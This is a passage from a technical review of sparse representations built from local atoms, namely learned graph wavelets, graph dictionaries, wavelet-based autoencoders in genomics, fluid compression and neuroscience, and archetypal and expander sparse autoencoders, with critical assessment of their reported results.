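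Signals that vary gradually can also have nearly sparse codes. Gavish, Nadler and Coifman proved in 2010 that if a signal is smooth with respect to the tree of regions, its Haar coefficients shrink exponentially from coarse levels to fine ones. Most of the fine coefficients are then small enough to drop. *Joint Hierarchical Representation Learning of Samples and Features via Informed Tree-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) restates the 2010 result. The proof assumes a balanced tree, in which no split is too uneven, but *Inference of a Dyadic Measure and its Simplicial Geometry* (2017) reports that natural trees for real datasets are not balanced.

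### Learning wavelets with an autoencoder

The wavelets so far depend only on the graph. Rustamov and Guibas (2013), in *Wavelets on Graphs via Deep Learning*, adapt them to a class of signals by training a stack of small autoencoders. They start with Haar wavelets and modify them using the lifting scheme, a standard way of building new wavelets out of old ones. The transform begins with the signal's values at single nodes and works towards larger regions. At each level:

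1. **Haar step.** Compute each region's average from the values of the smaller regions inside it. These averages form a vector ā. Then record how far the smaller regions' values are from the average in a vector of details, d̄. (One smaller region per average can be left out, since the others determine it.)
2. **Update.** Adjust the averages using the details: a = ā + Ud̄.
3. **Predict.** Use the adjusted averages to predict the details, and keep only the error: d = d̄ − Va.

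The transform stores d and passes a to the next level. Training sets the matrices U and V, but the steps are reversible for any U and V. Given a and d, one can compute d̄ = d + Va, then ā = a − Ud̄, and then undo the Haar step.

The update and predict steps together form a linear autoencoder whose input is d̄. The update step is the encoder and produces the hidden code a, with ā as an added offset. The predict step is the decoder, and its reconstruction error is d. Training minimizes a smoothed L1 penalty on d, so sparsity applies to the reconstruction error rather than the hidden code.

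This reverses the arrangement in an SAE, which has a sparse hidden code and discards its reconstruction error. Here the hidden code is a dense, coarser version of the signal, and the transform keeps the reconstruction errors as wavelet coefficients. The result is still a code over a dictionary. The inverse transform is linear, so each wavelet coefficient multiplies a fixed atom, as does the final average. There are as many atoms as nodes, so the dictionary is not overcomplete.

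Without further restrictions, training could find a useless solution. If U multiplied the details by a million and V divided by a million, the decoder would recover d̄ almost perfectly and the errors would nearly vanish for every signal, but only because all the information had moved into a. Rustamov and Guibas prevent this by tying the weights, making U the transpose of V, rescaled by the sizes of the regions. They also make each row of V sum to zero, so a constant signal has no details. Together, the two rules keep the signal's total the same at every level.

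V predicts the detail of a small region using only the average of the larger region that contains it and the averages of the larger region's immediate neighbours. All other weights are fixed at zero, which keeps each atom near its own region even if the training signals cover the whole graph.

The predict step can help with a signal that rises by one at each node of a long row. Nodes 3 and 4 have an average of 3.5, so the detail for node 3 is −0.5. Every pair has the same detail, so Haar wavelets need a nonzero coefficient for each pair. The neighbouring pairs have averages of 1.5 and 5.5. If V gives them weights of 1/8 and −1/8, it predicts (1.5 − 5.5)/8 = −0.5, and the stored detail is zero. (The tied update changes nothing here, because equal details cancel.) The same weights are harmful for the signal 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. They predict a slope that isn't there on both sides of the jump,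 which creates two nonzero details where Haar wavelets had none.

Training starts with all weights at zero, which gives ordinary Haar wavelets, and proceeds one level at a time from the finest to the coarsest. When no example signals are available, Rustamov and Guibas train on Laplacian eigenvectors with small eigenvalues because they assume future signals will be smooth.

### Roads, temperatures and faces

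Their first test on an irregular graph used the road network of Minnesota, with intersections as nodes. They trained the wavelets on 32 smooth eigenvectors and tested them on 100 continuous functions of the intersections' map coordinates, which the training had not used. When they kept only a given fraction of the details, choosing the largest, the learned wavelets reconstructed these functions better on average than Haar wavelets did. This shows that the method generalizes from one set of smooth signals to another, but its training already assumed that signals would be smooth.

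The second test used daily average temperatures from weather stations on the US mainland in 2012, with one signal for each of the 366 days. Rustamov and Guibas linked each station to its five nearest neighbours. They trained on one half of the year and tested on the other, and they report sparser representations on the test signals. One coarse atom resembled the country's broad temperature pattern.

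They also estimated each day's temperatures across the country from readings at 10 to 200 stations, using an L1 penalty to keep the details sparse. This gave lower errors than two standard methods that assume the signal is smooth over the whole graph. Here sparsity helped to estimate unobserved values as well as save storage.

The third test used photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, with each pixel linked to its eight nearest neighbours. Wavelets trained on half of the photographs reconstructed the other half better than the standard JPEG 2000 image wavelets did. This comparison favours the learned wavelets, because they were specialized for faces and the standard ones have to work for any image. Wavelets trained on smooth eigenvectors were no better than Haar wavelets, because faces have sharp edges and so are not smooth signals. The ramp and the jump show the same problem on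 a small scale.

The coarse atoms learned from faces looked like blurred faces, and the finer ones showed facial features. People can look at these atoms directly, as with Olshausen and Field's image patches. A blurred face is recognizable but combines many properties, so it is weak evidence that the atoms separate concepts.

In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer saw the lack of comparisons with other graph wavelets on irregular graphs as the main weakness of Rustamov and Guibas's paper. Rustamov and Guibas replied that Haar wavelets were the best available benchmark, because nobody had designed other graph wavelets to optimize sparsity. They added that in earlier work on filling in missing labels, spectral graph wavelets had performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than methods based on overall smoothness. They had also tried a different way of dividing the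 graphs into regions, with similar results.

Xu and colleagues later built lifting into graph neural networks. They compute the weights for the update and predict steps from the data at connected nodes, so the number of trained parameters doesn't grow with the graph. They also set small wavelet coefficients to zero. Other systems compute fixed wavelet coefficients and pass them to an autoencoder.

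### Dictionaries learned on graphs

Lifting adapts a set of perpendicular or nearly perpendicular atoms. One can also learn an overcomplete dictionary while still requiring its atoms to be local. Thanou, Shuman and Frossard (2014), in *Learning Parametric Dictionaries for Signals on Graphs*, assume that a few patterns recur in different parts of a graph, as a traffic jam might on different roads. They represent each pattern as a polynomial in the Laplacian,

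α₀I + α₁L + α₂L² + … + α_K L^K.

Column i of this matrix is the pattern centred on node i, and it is zero at nodes more than K edges from i. The dictionary consists of the columns for all the patterns, side by side. Learning alternates between OMP, which finds the codes, and an update of the numbers α₀ to α_K for each pattern.

This greatly reduces the number of parameters to learn. For a road network with 439 traffic detectors, two patterns with K = 10 give 878 atoms but only 22 parameters. An unstructured dictionary of the same size, such as the kind K-SVD learns, has 385,442 entries.

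Thanou and colleagues first tested their polynomial method on signals made from four known patterns on a graph of 100 nodes. With 400 training signals, it recovered the patterns roughly, and with 2,000 it recovered them more accurately. It also approximated new signals better than fixed spectral wavelets did. K-SVD did poorly with few training signals because its atoms tended to spread over the whole graph and it learned a pattern only where the training data contained it. The polynomial method assumes that a pattern can occur anywhere on the graph, which was true in this test.

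They then used three real datasets: the number of people taking photographs around Trafalgar Square each day, the daily duration of traffic bottlenecks in a Californian county, and activity in 90 regions of the brain. Dictionaries fitted to the data had clearly lower errors than the fixed spectral wavelets on all three. In *Topological Dictionary Learning*, Grimaldi, Battiloro and Di Lorenzo (2025) found a similar advantage for signals on the edges of a graph. They trained dictionaries on 21 days of traffic on the links of a German research network, and these approximated the traffic on seven other days much better than several fixed dictionaries did. With so few test signals, all from the same month, this is limited evidence about other networks. Grimaldi and colleagues point out that fixed dictionaries are faster to use but fail when the data don't match the assumptions behind them.

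A polynomial atom's shape depends on the graph around its centre, so it can fit a long, thin pattern poorly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Localization, Decomposition, and Dictionary Learning of Piecewise-Constant Signals on Graphs*, use atoms that can equal 1 on any connected set of nodes and 0 elsewhere. They learned 500 such atoms from hourly taxi pickups at 13,679 Manhattan intersections on every evening of 2015, with at most 30 active at a time.

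Some of these atoms were easy to name. One covered the area around Penn Station and was active most often at weekends. Another, near West 82nd Street, was active on the evening of 25 November, when crowds gather to watch the Thanksgiving parade balloons being inflated. Restricting atoms to connected areas helps because an atom spread thinly over the city would be hard to name. But the restriction also reduces accuracy, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary can't approximate signals as well as K-SVD can.

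They also decomposed individual signals, such as the number of restaurants at each intersection, into connected pieces. For the same number of coefficients, this gave a much lower error than fixed dictionaries or Laplacian eigenvectors. But the comparison favors their method because it counts only the coefficients. Their method also fits the shape of each piece to the signal, and describing an arbitrary shape takes far more information than identifying an atom in a fixed list.

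### When local atoms don't give sparse codes

Local atoms are a poor choice for signals that vary over the whole graph. Half a cosine wave along the row of eight nodes is a single Laplacian eigenvector, so one Fourier coefficient describes it exactly, while an exact description with Haar wavelets takes seven coefficients. The disadvantage is smaller if an approximation is enough, because the coarsest Haar wavelet alone captures 82% of this signal's squared size. Describing a steady rise from 1 to 8 exactly takes all eight Haar coefficients but only five Fourier coefficients.

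Thanou and colleagues saw a similar effect in their brain data. Atoms concentrated around single regions could give a poor approximation of the signals when the code was limited to a few atoms, because a few small patches can't cover activity throughout the brain. Locality became an advantage once the code could include more atoms. Increasing K makes the atoms less local by letting them reach further, and this reduced the error in one of their synthetic tests.

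Sparsity also requires that connected nodes tend to have similar values. Reordering the four 1s and four 5s from the first example as 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 5, 5 increases the number of nonzero Haar coefficients from two to six, because neighbouring nodes no longer tend to agree. Random noise has this problem on any graph.

Even when a signal is constant on one connected region, the atoms have to suit the region's shape. Chen and colleagues tried to find Central Park and Fifth Avenue in noisy signals on the Manhattan street network. In one example of each, a method designed for compact regions had an F1 score of 0.81 for the park but 0.24 for the avenue, while a method designed for long paths scored 0.24 for the park and 0.85 for the avenue. A fixed dictionary resisted noise well when it happened to contain an atom of the right shape and failed otherwise.

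Many datasets come without a graph. In *Learning heat diffusion graphs* (2016), Thanou, Dong and colleagues learn the edges along with the codes. They assume that each signal is a sum of a few sources whose heat has spread along the edges for some time. The atoms are the columns of e^(−τL), which are local when the diffusion time τ is small. Changing an edge changes the atoms around it, and the learning problem can have many local minima. In an experiment with a chemical tracer released into the atmosphere, the learned graph followed the tracer's path.

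## Autoencoders built on wavelets and other local atoms

Rustamov and Guibas trained autoencoders to shape the wavelets. Several later systems keep the wavelets fixed and pass a signal's wavelet coefficients to an ordinary autoencoder or a similar network. Their designers often call the result interpretable, which can mean that a large coefficient shows where a signal changes, or that a coefficient, or something computed from it, corresponds to a concept. The first is true by design because each fixed wavelet has a known place and scale, but the second can only be shown by experiment. If the autoencoder mixes the coefficients, their known locations don't help anyone interpret its code.

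### Genes as signals on a graph of cells

Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of single cells. Most methods for analysing these measurements compare cells. Venkat, Leone and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the gene space at single-cell resolution with gene signal pattern analysis*, compare genes instead. Their method, GSPA, aims to give similar codes to genes that are active in similar cells:

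1. Build a graph in which each cell is a node and edges link cells with similar overall gene activity.
2. Treat each gene as a graph signal whose value at a cell is the gene's activity there, scaled to length one.
3. Build diffusion wavelets on this graph, one per cell at each scale. The number of scales is the logarithm of the number of cells.
4. Take the inner product of each gene with every wavelet.
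5. Reduce these inner products to 2,048 principal components, and train an autoencoder to compress them to 128 numbers per gene.

The graph helps compare genes that are never active in the same cell. Suppose one gene is active only in one cell, a second only in a neighbouring cell, and a third only in a distant one. If each gene is represented as a list of its activity in every cell, all three are perpendicular and equally far apart. The coarser wavelets cover both neighbouring cells, so the first two genes get similar coefficients. More generally, Venkat and colleagues prove that two genes have similar wavelet coefficients if moving activity a short way along the graph would turn one pattern into the other.

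None of these steps makes the code sparse. Step 4 takes inner products and doesn't solve for a sparse code. The wavelets overlap, so even a gene whose pattern exactly matched one wavelet would have nonzero inner products with many others. The autoencoder minimizes only squared error, with no L1 penalty and no limit on how many code units are active. Its code is narrow, with 128 numbers, and none of them is tied to a place on the graph.

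Venkat and colleagues encountered this limitation when they used GSPA to predict how melanoma patients would respond to immunotherapy. They wanted to know which genes drove the predictions, so they replaced the autoencoder's code with five principal components per gene. They explain that a single coordinate of the code may not capture a main direction of variation, whereas the first principal component does by definition.

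The atoms can lose their exact locations even before the autoencoder is applied. A second version, GSPA+QR, replaces the wavelets at each scale with a smaller set of their linear combinations, which need not be centred on single cells. For datasets of more than 10,000 cells, GSPA by default merges similar cells first, so an atom may be centred on a group of cells. In a test of this merging, the resulting distances between genes had a correlation with the exact distances of 0.90 for GSPA and 0.71 for GSPA+QR.

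### GSPA against ten baselines

Venkat and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets from Splatter, a program that simulates single-cell measurements. The cells develop along a single path in one dataset, and along a path with two or three branches in the others. Each dataset began with 10,000 cells and 10,000 genes. Splatter provides each gene's true activity and a noisy version. About 85% of the noisy values were zero, to imitate real sequencing, which often fails to detect active genes.

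The first test measured whether genes with similar true activity had similar codes when the methods received only the noisy data. The ten baselines included the raw measurements, several graph neural networks and other methods that use the cell graph. Five of them, including the raw measurements, used the same kind of autoencoder as GSPA, so they differed from it mainly in the autoencoder's input. The other five used their own models. Venkat and colleagues report that GSPA+QR did best on all three datasets, followed by GSPA.

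The closest competitor was Eigenscore, which describes each gene by its inner products with the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are usually not local. When Venkat and colleagues varied the data preparation and graph construction on the single-path dataset, GSPA+QR ranked first in 15 of 24 combinations, Eigenscore in five and GSPA in four. Local atoms therefore had no consistent advantage over global ones. Using the cell graph seems to have mattered more. Methods that used it had an average rank of 2.9, compared with 8.1 for the rest, on a scale from 0 (best) to 11 (worst).

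A separate experiment gives better evidence for using several scales. Venkat and colleagues made signals that were nonzero at only one cell and tried to use each signal's code to predict that cell's position on the path. MAGIC, a baseline that smooths genes over the graph at one scale, became less accurate as they spaced the signals further apart, but GSPA did not.

### The localisation score

GSPA also gives each gene a localisation score, which should be high if the gene is active in one region of the graph and low if it is equally active everywhere. The score is the squared distance between the gene's wavelet coefficients and those of a constant signal. It uses the coefficients from step 4, so it doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

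To test the score, Venkat and colleagues made 250 artificial signals, each active in 500 cells. They drew these cells at random from a window covering between 20% and 100% of the developmental path, and checked whether narrower windows gave higher scores. They report that GSPA+QR again did best on all three datasets, with GSPA second, but their table ranks GSPA+QR fifth or sixth on the branching datasets. The table's column headings may be wrong, since they don't match the average ranks in the text.

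The score can also be high for a gene that is not localised. Take a ring of eight cells with equal edge weights and a walker that stays put half the time. All the wavelet coefficients of a constant signal are zero on this ring, so a gene's score is the sum of its squared coefficients. With wavelets at the four finest scales, a gene active in four neighbouring cells scores 0.11. A gene active in every other cell scores 0.50, even though its activity is spread evenly around the ring, because it changes at every edge. (GSPA+QR weights the coefficients differently and may not have this problem.)

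The score identified informative genes in real data. Venkat and colleagues used 2,638 human blood cells to draw one map of the cells from the top quarter of genes by score and another from the bottom quarter. The first map still separated the cell types, but the second did not.

Their largest case study used 39,704 immune cells from mice with acute or chronic viral infections. GSPA+QR sorted the genes into six groups, one of which contained genes that respond to type 1 interferon, a signal that cells release during viral infection. This group stayed active longer in chronic infections. For each method, Venkat and colleagues then compared the most localised genes in the group containing *Irf7*, a well-known interferon gene, with published lists of interferon genes. The match was strong for both versions of GSPA and weak for the other methods.

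This is experimental evidence that GSPA can find biologically meaningful groups of genes, although it concerns only one signature. The group is the meaningful unit here, since Venkat and colleagues did not try to name individual wavelets or coordinates of the 128-number code.

### Keeping 1% of the wavelet coefficients

Nouranizadeh, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the wavelet representation sparse in *Multilevel Graph Wavelet Compressed Sensing with Scale-Aware Neural Recovery*. Their system, GWCS, compresses fluid simulations, treating the pressure, density or velocity at the points of a mesh as a graph signal. It uses the spectral wavelets of Hammond and colleagues at four scales, plus the smooth atoms, which gives five coefficients per node. In the fluid tests, it keeps 1% of these coefficients, or 819 of 81,920 on a mesh of 16,384 nodes.

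GWCS selects these coefficients by a fixed rule. It divides the budget among the four scales and the smooth atoms in proportion to each set's sum of squared coefficients. Within each set, it draws coefficients at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares. Training affects only the decoder, a graph neural network that receives the selected coefficients and their positions. The output is the inverse wavelet transform of those coefficients plus a correction from the network.

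The surviving coefficients are inner products with an overcomplete dictionary, not the sparse code that OMP or L1 minimization would find. A smooth signal can have a sizeable inner product with the smooth atom at almost every node. For such a signal, GWCS mostly keeps smoothed values at scattered nodes and relies on the network to fill in the rest.

Nouranizadeh and colleagues tested how much the wavelets contribute by building a sparse graph autoencoder (SGAE) without them. Its encoder, also a graph neural network, turns the raw signal into a list of numbers at each node (128 in the larger version). A bottleneck keeps as many of these numbers in total as GWCS keeps wavelet coefficients, and a second network decodes them. Training adjusts the whole system, including the choice of numbers to keep.

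They first compared the two on noisy synthetic signals made from smooth Laplacian eigenvectors. GWCS had the lower error at all three budgets. At the smallest budget, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.194 for the SGAE. Results on the fluid simulations were more mixed. The table shows the root-mean-square error in each simulation's own units, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

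| Simulation | SGAE, 50,000 parameters | SGAE, 99,000 parameters | GWCS, 993,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure in a viscoelastic fluid | 0.0035 | 0.0037 | **0.0016** |
| Density of mixing hot and cold gas | 5.72 | **4.78** | 7.06 |
| Velocity in a turbulent flow | **0.287** | 0.328 | 0.316 |
| Pressure around a stalling wing | 3,211 | **2,480** | 9,119 |

GWCS more than halved the error on the viscoelastic fluid, but an SGAE did better on the other three. Nouranizadeh and colleagues explain that the viscoelastic signals have most of their energy at a few wavelet scales, while turbulent flows spread their energy over all the scales, so a budget of 1% loses too much. For the stalling wing, they suggest that the five fixed filters can't resolve the sharp changes in pressure at its front edge. Two classical methods, which keep the values at selected nodes and interpolate between them,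 also beat GWCS on the wing, with errors of 5,368 and 6,092 on a sample of the test data.

GWCS was more consistent on the mixing gas, where the larger SGAE's squared error had a standard deviation greater than its mean. But even on the viscoelastic fluid, GWCS's error averaged 39% of the signal's size.

The comparison is uneven in two ways. GWCS has 10 to 20 times as many parameters as the SGAEs. Nouranizadeh and colleagues describe a version of GWCS with 99,000 parameters, but their tables give no separate results for it. On the other hand, they count only the numbers kept, not the bits needed to record their positions. Each position takes about 8 bits when GWCS keeps one number in 100, and about 13 bits when the larger SGAE keeps one in 2,560.

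Nouranizadeh and colleagues call GWCS's compressed representation interpretable, and each surviving coefficient does have a known node and scale. Each number in the SGAE's code also belongs to a known node, but training determines what it measures there. The researchers did not test whether people or other programs can use this difference. The decoder's correction is also nonlinear, so changing one coefficient does not simply add more of a fixed atom to the output.

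### Wavelet embeddings without a sparse code

Another way to keep a representation readable is to tie each coordinate to a column of the original data. *MS-IMAP* (Deutsch, Yelibi and colleagues, 2026) links similar data points in a graph and treats each input feature, such as the activity of one gene, as a signal on that graph. It computes spectral wavelet coefficients for each feature at several scales. Training then adjusts the coefficients so that linked points have similar values and unlinked points have different ones. The final step sums the coefficients across scales, giving one coordinate for each input feature. MS-IMAP has no decoder, so it is not an autoencoder, and it has no sparsity penalty.

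This makes each coordinate easy to label, but the label may be incomplete. The training loss compares points using all the features at once, so the final value of one coordinate can depend on the others.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the labels by ranking features by importance and clustering the data with only the top ones. On a citation network and a single-cell dataset, features chosen from the MS-IMAP embedding gave better clusters than features chosen from the raw data. However, the embedding also gave better clusters when they used every coordinate. On the single-cell data, those clusters matched the known cell types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.48 for the raw features. The advantage with fewer features may therefore come from better coordinates rather than a better choice of features.

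In *Neurospectrum*, Bhaskar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) place the brain signals from each moment on a graph of spatial relationships and compute graph wavelets. An autoencoder then turns the recording into a path through its code space, with a regularization term that preserves the geometry of the activity over time. They interpret the path as a whole, through measures such as its curvature and loops, and don't give separate meanings to individual atoms. The method tracked synchronization in simulated oscillators, reconstructed visual stimuli from recordings of neurons, and identified markers of obsessive-compulsive disorder in brain scans.

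Graph scattering autoencoders discard more information about location. The scattering transform of Gao and colleagues applies diffusion wavelets to a signal, takes absolute values, and repeats this with further wavelets. It then summarises each result by sums over all the nodes, and the autoencoder compresses these sums. Moving a signal around a ring with equal edge weights leaves every sum unchanged. The sums are useful for comparing whole graphs whose nodes have no fixed order, such as molecules, but the code doesn't record where on the graph a pattern occurred.

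### Kernels that recur in time

In a recording over time, a local atom is a short pattern that starts at a particular moment. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025) use such atoms to explain the activity of single neurons in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*. Their method, deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL), models a neuron's activity as a sum of short response patterns called kernels. The dictionary contains each kernel at every possible starting time. Training learns the kernels' shapes, and the code gives the time and strength of each occurrence. The code is sparse because the events that trigger a response are rare.

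Suppose a neuron responds to an event with the kernel (1, 2, 1). One event of strength 1 occurs at step 1 and another of strength 2 at step 3. The responses overlap, and the recorded activity is (1, 2, 3, 4, 2). The activity from step 3 to step 5 adds up to 9, but the second event contributed only 8, since the first response had not finished. Given the kernel, the only code that exactly reproduces this recording is 1 at step 1, 2 at step 3 and zero elsewhere. Real recordings are noisy and often consist of counts of electrical spikes, so DUNL treats the counts as random, with an average that depends on the sum of the kernels.

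DUNL is a convolutional SAE with an unrolled encoder, so its learned weights can be read directly as a neuron's responses to events. Sharing a kernel across time also leaves few weights to learn. With 50-millisecond time steps, a one-second kernel has 20 weights, but it provides 181 atoms in a ten-second recording because it can start at 181 different steps and still fit.

Tolooshams and colleagues applied DUNL to four kinds of recording:

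- **Dopamine neurons in the midbrain.** These neurons respond both to how noticeable an event is (its salience) and to how much better or worse a reward is than expected. DUNL separated the two signals within single trials.
- **The thalamus during whisker stimulation.** DUNL detected events and estimated the neurons' responses to them at the same time.
- **The piriform cortex, which processes smells.** DUNL identified different types of response to randomly timed pulses of odour.
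- **Dopamine signals across the striatum.** The animals behaved freely, so there was no fixed schedule of events for the analysis to follow.

In the dopamine experiment, the strengths in the code were more informative about reward size than activity measured in hand-picked time windows. This supports the label "value" with evidence other than the kernel's shape.

How much DUNL discovers depends on what the researchers give it. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* describes a later use in which the researchers gave DUNL the times of the odour pulses. DUNL learned one kernel per neuron and estimated only the strength of each response. The times in the code are meaningful here because they came from the experimenters. In the recordings of freely behaving animals, the analysis can't rely on a fixed schedule, and its results are harder to check.

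Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise a further doubt about DUNL and other SAEs that researchers use to explain the activity of cells. They question whether the components, which a person usually has to label, are the true ones. This is hard to determine, for example, when two kernels always start together. If every reward triggers both a salience response and a value response, one can replace the two kernels with mixtures of them, adjust their strengths to match, and reconstruct the activity equally well. Even if we know exactly when the kernels occur, identifying the correct pair requires further assumptions about the kernels or their strengths, or events that trigger one response without the other.

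## Restricting the form of learned atoms

Learning atoms within a restricted family is a compromise between fixed wavelets and the unrestricted atoms of an ordinary SAE. Fixed wavelets have a known form but may suit the data badly, while unrestricted atoms may differ from run to run. Thanou and colleagues restricted atoms to polynomials on graphs, and DUNL restricts them to kernels in time. Three recent SAE designs impose other restrictions. One requires atoms to be averages of real activations, another allows them only a few nonzero entries, and the third requires them to be patterns that can appear anywhere in an image.

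Restricting the form of the atoms can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, because an unrestricted dictionary of the same size could contain the same atoms. Any benefit must be of another kind, such as less storage, closer agreement between runs, better performance on new data, or atoms that are easier to name.

### Archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of the training activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the activations were (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), for example, an atom could be any point on the line segment from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Fel and colleagues were concerned that an unconstrained atom can point in a direction unrelated to any real activation, and that small changes in the data or the autoencoder's starting weights can then produce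 a very different dictionary.

Learning a separate weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations is infeasible. K-means therefore summarises the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, and only the weights on these centres are trained. A relaxed version also lets each atom move a limited distance from its weighted average of the centres.

On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the restriction seemed to make the learned atoms more similar across training runs with almost no loss in explained variance. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. Their explained variances were 0.893 and 0.895, respectively.

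Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this agreement to the starting atoms. In the published code, every archetypal run starts from the same dictionary, with its atoms at k-means centres. To separate the effect of the starting atoms from that of the archetypal constraint, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting atoms. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from two runs, so lower values mean closer agreement.

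| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the same start, the ordinary SAE agreed more closely between runs than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random weights. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the restriction slowed convergence. These experiments used one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search for better settings. The restriction might help elsewhere,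 but Fel and colleagues' comparison can't show that it does, because they never varied the archetypal SAE's starting atoms.

A second problem with the cosine measure is that activations often lie far from the origin, so k-means centres share a large average vector that makes any two of them look similar. On Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between different centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues report standardizing their data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

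Fel and colleagues also ran two more direct tests of interpretability. In the first, they took the direction that an image classifier uses for each class and found the closest atom. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity on the vision model ViT was 0.50 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.29 for TopK. In the second, they made collages of four objects from a known set of 9 to 20 and trained SAEs with exactly one atom per object. They measured how accurately the best atom for each object indicated whether that object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94% and TopK 81%. The TopK result is poor, because an atom that never responded would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set.

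This is the best evidence that any of the three restrictions improves interpretability. However, Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat these two tests, and the k-means start may also explain the results, because a cluster centre can already be close to the average activation for a class or an object.

The hull also excludes some correct atoms. Suppose the activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) are sums of a horizontal and a vertical concept, both always present. Neither concept's direction passes through the hull, so no archetypal atom can match it. The relaxed version can correct this only if it allows atoms to lie far enough from the hull. If activations are sums of many concepts, as the superposition hypothesis holds, few concepts may occur alone.

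### Expander SAEs

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Rodrigo Mendoza-Smith restricts each atom to d nonzero entries, where d is much smaller than the number of dimensions. A fixed random mask selects each atom's coordinates before training, and training adjusts only the values at those coordinates. The encoder computes inner products with the same atoms and keeps the k largest. Because the encoder and decoder share these sparse atoms, the SAE needs few parameters.

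The mask should keep the overlap between atoms' coordinates small. If each atom has d coordinates, s atoms can touch at most ds different coordinates. The mask is an expander if every set of s atoms, for s up to a given size, touches at least (1 − ε)ds different coordinates, for some small ε. For example, two atoms with coordinates {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} touch five of a possible six coordinates, so ε must be at least 1/6. Random masks are expanders with high probability when the dimensions are suitable, but checking whether a particular mask is an expander is NP-hard.

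Expanders came into use in compressed sensing because they allow sparse measurements. *Efficient and Robust Compressed Sensing using High-Quality Expander Graphs* (2008) describes an earlier result of Berinde and Indyk, who showed that a matrix of zeros and ones built from an expander approximately preserves L1 distances between sparse codes. Mendoza-Smith extends this to learned values. The extension depends on how evenly each atom spreads its weight over its d coordinates. Let β be √d times the largest absolute entry in any unit-length atom, so that β is 1 if all the entries have the same size and √d if one entry carries everything. If the mask expands for all sets of up to 2k atoms and

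2β²ε < 1,

then no two codes with at most k active atoms produce the same point.

The proof takes the difference between two such codes, which has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, and adds its atoms one at a time from the largest coefficient to the smallest. Because of expansion, the first r atoms reuse at most εdr coordinates from earlier atoms. No entry exceeds β/√d, so the contributions at reused coordinates are too small to cancel the rest. The total can therefore be zero only if the two codes are identical.

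Uniqueness is a modest benefit, since the spark condition already guarantees it for almost every dense dictionary at this sparsity. The theorem also limits how far apart two codes can be when their reconstructions nearly agree, but the trained models don't meet its condition. With 512 dimensions, d = 7 and k = 64, a set of 128 atoms has 896 nonzero entries in only 512 coordinates, so ε must be at least 0.43 and β would have to be below 1.08. With d = 50, even β = 1 is too large. In Mendoza-Smith's measurements on Pythia-70M, no setting met the condition, and he presents the theorem as motivation for the design.

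### Storage and fidelity

Mendoza-Smith mainly measures recovered loss. Replacing an activation with zeros greatly increases the language model's prediction loss, and recovered loss is the share of this increase that the SAE's reconstruction avoids. The table gives results for k = 64 at layer 12 of two models with 2,048-dimensional activations. It includes two small dense SAEs with as many learned decoder values as the expander SAEs listed above them.

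| SAE | Learned decoder values | Qwen2.5-3B: recovered loss | Llama-3.2-1B: recovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, 16,384 atoms, d = 7 | 114,688 | 0.828 | 0.608 |
| Expander, 16,384 atoms, d = 30 | 491,520 | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| Dense, 240 atoms | 491,520 | 0.906 | 0.767 |
| Expander, 16,384 atoms, d = 102 | 1,671,168 | 0.919 | 0.758 |
| Dense, 816 atoms | 1,671,168 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Dense, 16,384 atoms | 33,554,432 | 0.983 | 0.958 |

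On Qwen, the expander SAE with d = 7 has 293 times fewer decoder values than the full dense SAE and keeps 84% of its recovered loss, but on Llama it keeps only 63%. Recovered loss is a lenient measure. On Qwen, the length of the reconstruction error averaged 76% of the activation's length with d = 7 and 49% with the dense SAE.

The small dense SAEs recovered more loss than expander SAEs with the same number of decoder values. Replacing the encoders with OMP almost closed the gap at 491,520 values, but at 1,671,168 the dense SAE on Llama still led 0.88 to 0.80. Expander SAEs are therefore not the most compact way to store a good reconstruction of these models, but they keep 16,384 candidate concepts instead of a few hundred. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, expander SAEs beat dense ones of equal size by between 0.10 and 0.21.

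Two further controls on Pythia-70M tested whether the choice of coordinates matters:

- **Clustered masks.** Mendoza-Smith divided the coordinates into separate blocks of d and confined each atom to one block, so that many atoms shared exactly the same coordinates. With d = 200 there were only two blocks. The share of atoms that were never active rose from 0.7% to 6.2%, and recovered loss fell from 0.902 to 0.829. With d = 7 or 50, the clustered masks had slightly lower reconstruction errors than the expanders, although more of their atoms were inactive.
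- **Pruned masks.** He trained a dense SAE, kept the d largest entries of each atom, and trained again. This recovered more loss than a random mask at every d (0.934 against 0.902 with d = 200), but it required two rounds of training.

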